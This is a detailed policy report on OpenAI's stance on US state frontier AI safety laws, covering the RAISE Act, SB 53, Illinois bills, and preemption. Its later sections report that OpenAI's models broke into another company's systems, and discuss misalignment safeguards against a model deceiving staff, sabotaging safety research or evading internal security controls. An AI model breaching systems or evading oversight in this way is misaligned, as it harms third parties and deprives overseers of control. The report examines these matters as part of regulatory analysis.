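| Who has the main duties | Companies that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Same |
| Distilled models | Covered if computing cost over $5 million | No separate rule | Same |
| Size of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same |
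| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | Same |
| Safety plan | Published before release | Published, and must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each risk | Slightly stricter wording |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | Stricter; SB 53 allows 15 days |
| Oversight | No new office | New office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules | Stricter; SB 53 has no equivalent |
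| Maximum main penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Same for a first violation, higher for later ones |

The sponsors' biggest loss was the ban on releasing dangerous models. Under the final text, a developer can release a model that poses a serious risk as long as it follows its own published framework and makes the required disclosures. The definition of harm became broader, since it requires fewer victims and now includes a model evading its operators' control. But without the ban, the definition mostly determines what a developer must write about and report.

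Removing the test based on computing cost mattered less to OpenAI than to other companies, since OpenAI is covered either way. City & State pointed out that many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors while earning little, and that the test would also have covered companies in countries such as China, where revenue is generally lower. This is in tension with one of Lehane's arguments to Newsom that August, that state rules would burden American companies but not their Chinese rivals. The June text would have applied to those rivals on paper, though New York might have struggled to enforce it against them.

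The sponsors did better on incident reporting. Hochul's first proposal gave companies 15 days to report an incident and required a report only if one had definitely happened. The final text gives them 72 hours and requires a report if they reasonably believe one has occurred. The June version also required a report when a company believed a threat was imminent.

Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". Berman and Oberfield judged that the RAISE Act does not go substantively further than SB 53. Gounardes has the better case on enforcement, because New York has shorter deadlines, higher penalties for repeat violations and a permanent regulator. But California better protects employees who want to report a danger, since the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

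### What did OpenAI say about the June text?

OpenAI appears to have said nothing publicly about the RAISE Act, and the opposition on record came mainly from other organisations. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* is a joint letter against the bill, signed by NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress, the Business Software Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, among others, but by no AI developer.

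The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was especially active. It signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York in 2025 and spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other state bills, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to campaign through social media and petitions. Neither the letter nor this campaign is evidence of what OpenAI thought.

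Press reports on New York's lobbying records mention other companies. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. Its *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reported that Anthropic registered to lobby in the state for the first time in July 2025. These reports don't rule out lobbying by OpenAI. Axios did not name the lobbyists who pressed for the Californian model. They argued for uniform state laws, much as OpenAI had in its August 2025 blog post, but any company already subject to SB 53 had reason to do the same.

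One article, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), claims that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year, then suddenly declared their support a month after Hochul signed it. The article gives no source for the lobbying and presents it as common knowledge. It also gets the timing wrong for OpenAI, which welcomed the law when Hochul signed it. OpenAI may have lobbied against the act, but this article is too weak a basis for stating that as fact.

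張 also described an October 2026 New York City Council hearing where representatives of the same four companies testified. They could not promise to automatically hold back a model that had not passed independent safety tests, and they mostly avoided the question of legal liability. If the account is accurate, this is the closest OpenAI came to addressing the idea behind the June bill's release ban. But the answer was general and came more than a year after the bill, and the ban did not depend on independent tests.

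### How the sponsors used OpenAI's words and actions

Bores and Gounardes twice cited OpenAI in support of their bill while it awaited Hochul's decision. In *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, on 31 July 2025, Gounardes and Bores (2025) quoted Sam Altman as saying that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant" and that the world was not taking OpenAI's warnings seriously. They replied that Altman was right and that "the time to regulate AI to prevent catastrophe is now".

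Altman's warning supports the view that the risk is real, but it doesn't show that he wanted New York to regulate it. In May he had told senators that he favoured a single, light-touch federal framework. The sponsors' headline paired "Sam Altman is right" with a call to pass the RAISE Act, which could easily have given the impression that he had endorsed the bill, though they did not claim this.

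Gounardes and Bores (2025) made a better second argument on 21 August, in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and many other companies had agreed to follow the EU code of practice. Gounardes and Bores argued that this disproved the claim that safeguards like theirs were bad for business or impossible to follow. They wrote that the companies' decision "makes clear that was always a lie".

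Ten days earlier, Lehane had told Newsom that California did not need to apply its own rules to OpenAI because the company was signing the EU code. The sponsors said that companies willing to sign the code could also comply with a law in New York. Both claims could be true, since a requirement can be both feasible and redundant. But once OpenAI had signed, it would have had trouble arguing that it couldn't write a safety framework or report serious incidents within days, because the code requires both.

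The argument does not apply to the strictest parts of the June bill. Under the code, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, while New York's attorney general could have asked a court to find a risk unreasonable and impose a penalty of up to $30 million. A company could sincerely accept the code and still consider that unworkable. Signing is also weak evidence about whether the bill was bad for business, because a company might accept burdens in Europe that it would rather not face at home. The accusation of lying could fairly apply only to those who had called the safeguards impossible, and there is no public record of OpenAI saying that about the RAISE Act.

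### Lehane's statement in December

After the signing, Lehane said in a statement to The New York Times, which Andrews reproduced, that OpenAI believed a national safety standard set by federal legislation "remains the best way to protect people and support innovation". But he called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction". Anthropic also expressed support for the law, and both companies indicated to the newspaper that having similar legislation in two large state economies was good for policy overall.

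Lehane endorsed the similarity between the two laws. He didn't praise any particular duty or mention the 72-hour deadline, the new office or the higher penalties, which are the main ways New York's law differs from California's. He also didn't say whether OpenAI would have accepted the June bill, and his statement doesn't show whether the company had worked against that bill or ignored it.

Lehane was also commenting before the final wording was public. Legislators introduced the amending bill only on 6 January, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But Hochul's announcement, which appears in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, had already described the 72-hour deadline, the penalties and the oversight office. Lehane could have known about these additions and still thought the law close enough to California's.

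Others in the industry welcomed the law for the same reason. Tech:NYC (2025), a New York technology trade group, said that largely aligning the RAISE Act with California's law was a positive step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Its statement shows that approving the December deal did not imply approving the bill the sponsors had written, though the group does not speak for OpenAI.

Lawyers disagreed about how close the two laws are. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggested the amendment could make it easier for large developers to comply in both states. The law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act*, called some of the remaining provisions "a marked departure" from California's law and said New York had created "another unique state standard". A company can reuse most of its work on the framework and the transparency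 reports, which fits Morrison Foerster's view, but OpenAI has to set up a separate process for New York's incident reporting and registration, which fits Wiley's.

Lehane's statement was also politically awkward, because President Trump had issued his executive order against state AI laws eight days before the signing. Berman and Oberfield described Hochul's signature as an "ostensible act of defiance". OpenAI praised the result while still asking Congress for a federal standard, which Trump also wanted. These positions were compatible, because a company can prefer one federal law and still prefer two similar state laws to two different ones. In 2026 OpenAI went further and counted the RAISE Act as part of a national baseline.

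### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Bores was running for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up while the bill awaited Hochul's decision. The decisive contest was the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. In November 2025 a super PAC called Leading the Future said it would campaign against him. A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates.

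Leading the Future favours light regulation of AI. Its donors include Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and Andreessen Horowitz, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the group had raised over $100 million and become involved in nearly 30 races.

The group attacked Bores over the RAISE Act. Andrews quoted it calling the June version a "clear example" of badly informed, inconsistent state rules, which it said would hold the country back and help China win the AI race. The San Francisco Public Press also described "a three-month blitz" by the group to steer the bill's contents.

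The group had spent more than $7 million on advertising against Bores, according to an Associated Press report that Newsday carried before the vote. NOTUS later reported a total of roughly $8 million. Bores complained that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow Democrat, by about four points, 39.1 percent to 35.0, according to an early count in AInauten's news digest *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. It is hard to say how much Leading the Future contributed to the result. NOTUS reported that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former New York mayor, spent $10 million supporting Lasher. Axios warned against treating the result as a simple victory for the AI industry's money.

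AInauten reported that pro-Bores committees with ties to Anthropic spent $19.26 million, against $8.15 million from Leading the Future. Those figures total about $27 million, well above the roughly $20 million in AI-related spending that the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* reported for the whole race. Whichever total is right, Leading the Future's opponents on AI probably outspent it. Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return for their money across 35 elections.

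Some coverage treated this as OpenAI's campaign. Fortune presented the primary as a contest between companies like Anthropic, which favour more regulation, and companies like OpenAI, which want more freedom to innovate. The Associated Press described Leading the Future as a group underwritten by OpenAI's investors. Andreessen Horowitz, which funds the group, does invest in OpenAI, but its political spending is not OpenAI's. Brockman's donations were also his own, and none of these accounts shows OpenAI giving company money to the group.

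It is less clear how OpenAI draws the line between the company and its president. By the spring of 2026, the group Brockman had helped fund was buying advertisements against Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, which Lehane had welcomed a few months earlier. Lehane may have been sincere, since a super PAC's donors don't choose each of its targets, and someone could accept the amended law and still fear what Bores would propose in Congress. But Manhattan voters who knew that OpenAI's president was a donor had little reason to guess that his company approved of the law.

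### What the law now requires of OpenAI

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) noted that when Hochul signed the chapter amendment in March 2026, the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws, and that preemption could affect New York's law. The law's duties begin on 1 January 2027.

The new regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, within the Department of Financial Services. On 21 September Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, who became the state's deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. She opened the registration portal on 10 November. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* named OpenAI among the companies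 that must register by 1 January.

OpenAI must file a disclosure statement when it registers. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of a model or the information changes materially. After notice and a hearing, the state can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for certain filing failures and false statements, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A spokesperson declined to tell reporters how the state would act against a company that failed to register.

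OpenAI must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of learning facts that give it a reasonable belief that the incident has happened. It must meet this deadline even if its investigation is unfinished, and it can amend the report later. If it finds that the incident also poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another appropriate authority within 24 hours of that discovery. Infobae reported that this warning does not replace the report to DIGIT.

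OpenAI must also send DIGIT summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models its own staff use. Under the department's current guidance, summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so the one for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April. A company can agree on a different schedule with the office.

New York is also building its own AI expertise. Kwon had argued against SB 1047 partly because states lacked such expertise and would compete with Washington for it. On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre will have more than 80 New York researchers and access to Empire AI, a $500 million public-private computing project. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*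 reported that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it will not be able to test a model before release unless the developer cooperates. It therefore cannot replace CAISI's testing of unreleased models.

On 17 November the attorney general announced a unit dedicated to enforcing AI laws, the National Law Review reported. The rules could also become stricter, because the Department of Financial Services has broad power to write new ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul has said she is looking for ways to build on the law. In September she raised the possibility of requiring safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. SB 1047 would have required developers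 to be able to shut down their models, but SB 53 does not require this. Such a rule would therefore move New York away from the Californian model, which Lehane had welcomed the state for joining.

As of late November 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have commented publicly on the portal, the reporting schedule or the idea of a kill switch, and no one had publicly confirmed that it had registered.

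## What does OpenAI mean by reverse federalism?

Reverse federalism is OpenAI's name for states passing matching frontier safety laws that Congress later turns into a national standard. In May 2026, Chris Lehane told Politico (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*) that he wanted "a bunch of the big states" to mirror one another, creating a de facto national standard. OpenAI formally defined the term in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation dated 2 June. Six weeks later, Lehane set out what he wanted from the states in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026).

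OpenAI still wants a single federal law, as Kwon did when he opposed SB 1047, but it now treats state laws as a way to get one.

### How it is meant to work

The two documents together describe four steps:

1. A state passes a frontier safety law, and other large states copy its main requirements. Lehane credits California with the disclosure rules, New York with showing that another state could adopt them, and Illinois with adding independent verification.
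2. When enough large states have similar laws, developers face much the same duties across the country, even though Congress has passed nothing.
3. Congress writes the shared requirements into federal law and adds what states can't easily provide, chiefly testing by a stronger CAISI.
4. The federal law preempts state laws on the same risks.

Lehane did not name the fourth step in his July post or in another in September. A reader who saw only those posts could easily think reverse federalism simply meant endorsing state regulation.

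Politico called the plan a backup strategy, adopted after the industry had spent nearly a year unsuccessfully pressing Congress to block state AI laws. Lehane said that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate anyway, and that the only question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose.

Lehane modelled the plan on data privacy, where industry lobbyists had pushed for near-identical state laws across the country. Congress never passed a federal privacy law, so the plan's third step didn't happen there. Companies may not mind this much, because they can get fairly uniform rules from the states alone.

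According to Politico, privacy advocates saw those laws as giveaways, particularly because they prevented people from suing over violations. Lehane replied that OpenAI was asking for relatively strong safety rules, and that government involvement would give the public more confidence in AI. But the frontier laws also give private citizens no general right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce them in each of the three states, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

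Lehane also told Politico that he and OpenAI's other lobbyists had particular success in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors, whom he called "incredibly important". He said Newsom and Hochul worried that their states would lose some of the AI economy if the laws were too strict. This is more than OpenAI had said in public about either bill.

Nathan Calvin of Encode gave Politico a similar account, accusing OpenAI of watering down the RAISE Act, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's law. Newsom's spokesperson denied that "any one stakeholder" had engineered the governor's decisions, and Hochul's office didn't comment. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence, but because OpenAI and its critic agree on the main point, OpenAI very probably lobbied Hochul to follow California's model. How much difference it made is unknown.

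### What OpenAI accepts from the states

In July Lehane said state laws should share three core elements. Developers should have a documented safety framework with risk assessments, and disclose the assessments and their results. They should report serious safety incidents. Independent auditors should check the developers.

He acknowledged that bills often carry "additional provisions to secure the votes needed for passage", but warned that states would drift into "policy creep" and a patchwork if they lost discipline about the core. The list OpenAI wrote for Congress in June is longer.

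| Requirement | Core element for states (July) | In the federal blueprint (June) | State laws that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework and risk assessments | Yes | Yes | California, New York, Illinois |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | California, New York, Illinois |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | Yes | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Not listed | Yes | California, Illinois |
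| Security for unreleased model weights | Not listed | Yes | California and New York, as a topic the framework must cover |
| Government testing before release | No; a federal task | Yes, once CAISI is ready | None |

Lehane wrote that the three states had aligned on the core elements, but only Illinois requires audits, so either California and New York lack a core element or Illinois has gone beyond the common standard. The list of core elements seems to have grown when OpenAI accepted an addition, so it is a poor guide to which future additions the company would accept and which it would call policy creep.

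The three core elements leave out whistleblower protection, so a state that passed only those would protect staff no better than the RAISE Act does. The omission doesn't show that OpenAI opposes such protection, since the company asked for it in federal law and Lehane repeated the request in July.

Lehane did not want states to manage significant national security risks, or in effect make national security decisions for the whole country. He also did not want them to conduct highly technical reviews of models, because federal experts have the resources, the expertise and access to classified systems. Kwon had used much the same argument in 2024 against any state regulation of frontier models. Lehane's narrower version is easier to defend and does not conflict with the three laws, since none of them makes state officials responsible for testing unreleased models.

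OpenAI left youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education and literacy to the states. Kwon's list had included bias in hiring and deepfakes. Neither appears in the 2026 documents, though OpenAI gave the 2026 list only as examples.

### Illinois

OpenAI backed two different bills in Illinois in the spring of 2026. The first, SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed on 4 February, would have protected developers from lawsuits.

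The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have exempted a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report. The bill defined critical harm much as New York's June 2025 text had, with the same minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

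So a merely careless developer would have been immune from claims over the worst disasters but not over smaller ones. Suppose a developer negligently released a model that helped someone make a nerve agent. If the attack killed 150 people, their families would have had no claim against the developer. If it killed 60 and injured nobody else, the families could have tried to sue under existing law.

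Quartz (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill. OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said it backed "approaches like this" because they focused on reducing serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, testifying for OpenAI, argued against a patchwork of state requirements and called for a federal framework. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass because its approach to corporate liability was so weak.

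#### Did SB 3444 repeat the 2025 request?

It did, with some added conditions. Under the bill, a developer would have qualified for the protection if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice, or entered into an agreement with a federal agency. Lehane had offered Newsom the same two options in August 2025.

The Illinois version required more of the developer, which had to have produced a safety protocol substantially similar to the one the bill described. A federal agreement had to give the agency access to the developer's models, provide for evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and let the government release information about its evaluations of publicly released models. The developer also had to certify to the attorney general that its agreement met these terms. But the clause did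 not expressly require a developer that relied on the EU code to publish its protocol, or to comply with the code after agreeing to be bound by it.

SB 3444 also offered a different reward for agreeing to the EU code. Lehane had asked California to excuse developers from duties that the state could enforce. SB 3444 imposed almost no such duties, because a developer that published nothing would only have lost the legal protection. Agreeing to the EU code would instead have helped a developer escape liability for a catastrophe.

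Another clause would have accepted compliance with a "substantially similar" framework in another state, so following SB 53 might have been enough too. The whole act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. These clauses closely match OpenAI's letter, but the bill's text and official history don't show who drafted them.

#### The change of position

OpenAI retreated in May, when Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (Transformer report, reproduced in Miller 2026, *It's just a bill*). She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach and offered a path towards national standards, and that some people had taken the company's silence on the safe harbour as an endorsement.

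The explanation is weak, because the safe harbour was nearly the whole bill. The protocol, the transparency report, and the clauses on the EU code and federal agreements were all conditions for getting that protection, so without it no developer would have had to publish anything. It's hard to see which other part of the bill OpenAI could have been supporting. Transformer also quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who had called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

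SB 3444 never got out of committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that on 22 May the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, where it had started.

Around the time of Niedermeyer's testimony, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, which AI safety organisations supported. The bill began in February as SB 3261. Fortune reported that in April it also covered children's safety and would have made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. MultiState describes the version that passed as narrowly focused on frontier models and the most severe harms, so legislators apparently dropped those provisions.

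SB 315 follows SB 53 and the RAISE Act closely but requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Auditors must meet rules on competence and conflicts of interest, and the law also covers publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53 already requires the anonymous reporting channels, monthly updates and quarterly summaries that the law firm lists as improvements on California's whistleblower rules, but access to the Illinois attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline appears to be new.

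Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, after the House passed it unanimously. He said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Two days later, Crowell & Moring told clients in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the three states had created "what is essentially a national framework", which is the second step of OpenAI's sequence.

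SB 315 is also the first of the three laws that OpenAI endorsed while it was still a bill. Calvin told Politico he would have expected the company to push for a copy of the California and New York laws, without audits. He was pleasantly surprised, and thought Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset" after a period of reactive and haphazard state lobbying by OpenAI. The endorsement probably did OpenAI little political harm, since the bill was popular and the company had just been criticised over SB 3444. But OpenAI did accept a yearly audit that California had removed from SB 53 a year earlier, and in September it said it also supported independent audits in a Massachusetts bill.

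### Would the blueprint preempt state laws?

OpenAI wrote that once a comprehensive federal framework was in place, policymakers should preempt state laws "that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". The risks it names are cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are mostly about these risks, so the plan would probably override the main parts of all three.

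In exchange, Congress would make most of the states' requirements federal. OpenAI also proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, once CAISI had the expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI's March 2025 proposal was voluntary, but the 2026 version has mandatory duties, "enforceable consequences" and no "blanket safe harbors", though that wording would still allow narrower ones. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, pointed out that OpenAI doesn't explain whether a company that followed the federal rules would be immune from lawsuits or could only cite its compliance as evidence of due care.

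Khan's main worry is that Congress could preempt the states, and so end California's working law, before a federal system is ready to replace it. Congress could override state law in one sentence, but the federal system would need evaluation methods, definitions and qualified auditors that don't yet exist.

OpenAI's wording partly addresses this, because preemption comes only with the federal framework "in place". But "in place" could mean when Congress passes the framework or when CAISI is able to run it, and those dates might be years apart. The gap would also vary by subject: Congress could copy SB 53's disclosure rules and penalties at once, as Khan accepts, while ways to measure loss of control and recursive self-improvement would take much longer. A law could avoid most of the problem by keeping each state duty in force until its federal equivalent was working.

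She also expects years of litigation over the phrase "the same frontier safety risks". For example, a state might require chatbot companies to check whether teenagers can get instructions for making a toxin. The state could call that youth protection, which OpenAI would leave to the states, and a developer could call it frontier safety.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, was friendlier than he had been about OpenAI's conduct over SB 53. He called the blueprint a serious starting point, but wanted Congress to preempt only state rules similar to the federal ones, such as those on audits and frameworks. If it preempted the whole subject and then never acted again, nobody could fix what the federal law had left out. He also feared that Congress would water down state laws that were already compromises. He reported that Calvin liked much of the blueprint but was very wary of accepting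 preemption.

### What is reversed?

One could object that this is ordinary federalism, since states have long tried out policies that Congress later copied. Both Lehane and the blueprint use the familiar phrase for this, "laboratories of democracy".

OpenAI's version differs by giving states less freedom. States acting as laboratories would try different laws, but Lehane wants them to pass laws that mirror one another. Congress can also set a national minimum and let states go further, whereas OpenAI wants a single framework that replaces state law on the subject. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, used the same phrase at a panel in December 2026 to argue against broad preemption (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His bill would require safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees who disclose problems.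 He withdrew it earlier in the year and plans to bring it back.

Lehane softened the demand for uniformity in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place" and that states should "raise the bar" until Congress acts. Two months earlier, he had been warning states about policy creep. He attributed some of the company's changes of mind to the recent jump in AI capabilities, and OpenAI had by then begun asking California for stricter rules than SB 53's. But under the blueprint, states could not raise the bar on frontier safety once a federal law passed.

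Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasted Lehane's support for the state route with Leading the Future, a super PAC that Greg Brockman helps fund and that wants to preempt state AI laws. But Brockman is giving his own money, and OpenAI's blueprint also ends in preemption. The company differs from the super PAC mainly in the short term, because it wants to build on the state laws first.

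### The executive order and Congress

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly supported or opposed President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws. The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The White House order that OpenAI praised in its blueprint was the June 2026 order on advanced AI security.

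OpenAI's other statements suggest that it prefers a different method. Eight days after Trump signed the order, Lehane welcomed the RAISE Act. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks Congress to preempt state laws, and only with a federal framework in place, while the order targets state laws without providing a framework. These statements don't criticize the order, and OpenAI had a reason not to, since it was working with the administration on a framework for testing models.

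OpenAI has spoken favorably of federal bills but has avoided committing to them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in early June that would preempt state laws for three years. In July, Lehane called their work "a productive step forward" and many of the provisions "worthy of support". He did not endorse the draft as a whole or comment on the three-year term.

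The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under the bill, states could not place "new substantive obligations" on developers to report incidents, disclose risks or undergo outside audits. Those subjects are almost the same as the three core elements Lehane had listed eight days earlier. States would keep their generally applicable laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that deploy AI.

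OpenAI does not appear to have taken a public position on the introduced bill. In September, Lehane urged Congress to act before it adjourned and wrote that the company expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but he didn't name a bill.

On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing the clause with "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws, but states could keep or pass laws that protected people more. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Democrats will control the House from January. The change would prevent the last step of OpenAI's sequence, because developers could still face different rules in different states after Congress had acted. It would fit Lehane's September remark about not freezing requirements better than the blueprint's "single national framework". As of early December 2026, OpenAI did not appear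 to have said whether it would accept a floor.

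## What has OpenAI asked of SB 53 since the law took effect?

OpenAI has asked California to make SB 53 stricter. In August 2026 it proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation and to defend their systems better against those models. A month earlier, OpenAI's own models had broken into another company's systems, and state officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. By then OpenAI had also faced the first public accusation that it had broken the law.

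### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, claimed that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the claim on 10 February. The claim was serious because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

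The dispute is about the misalignment safeguards required by OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which rates models by how dangerous their abilities are in areas such as cybersecurity. A model rated "High" in cybersecurity needs strong security controls, safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access, and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". The misalignment safeguards are meant to protect against a model working against its own developer, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place.

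OpenAI answered that it had not needed these safeguards. It reads its framework as requiring them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

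The framework uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the safeguards doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI's best argument is that the heading of the safeguards column describes them as "risk-specific", so the misalignment safeguards would apply only to the risk beside them, which arises only if the model has long-range autonomy. The table is badly drafted and this reading is possible, but it isn't the most natural one, since anyone checking what a High model needs would find the requirement stated without conditions. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

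OpenAI's argument about the model itself is weaker. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. It was less cautious about long-range autonomy, which it admits it has no definitive way to measure. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, and concluded that the model hadn't shown this ability. If it had also asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, it might have needed the safeguards even on its own reading. The Midas Project made a similar point, noting that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

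The Midas Project's case also has a gap. The framework calls for misalignment safeguards only when a model is used at large scale inside OpenAI. For public release, it calls for safeguards against misuse. A breach would therefore depend on how widely OpenAI's own staff were using the model, which neither side addressed in the arguments Nolan reported.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not publicly taken a side. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), but the case he discussed was xAI's generation of sexual images. As of early December 2026, he did not appear to have announced any action over the complaint. Nolan mentions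 a possible penalty of several million dollars, but that would require several violations because the maximum is $1 million for each.

An independent auditor could have checked how OpenAI used the model internally, but legislators had removed audits from SB 53. That same week, Senator Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law. He predicted audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

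### The August request

OpenAI's global affairs team published its request on LinkedIn on Friday 21 August 2026. The Next Web and *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) both place it on that Friday, though some reports, such as *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026), give 22 August. According to The Next Web, no other major AI laboratory had yet called for changes to the law.

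The post called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety" and proposed two amendments, which Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quoted:

- Developers would have to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. The post defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.
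- Developers would have to strengthen cybersecurity "throughout the model-development lifecycle", specifically to stop models from getting around internal security controls.

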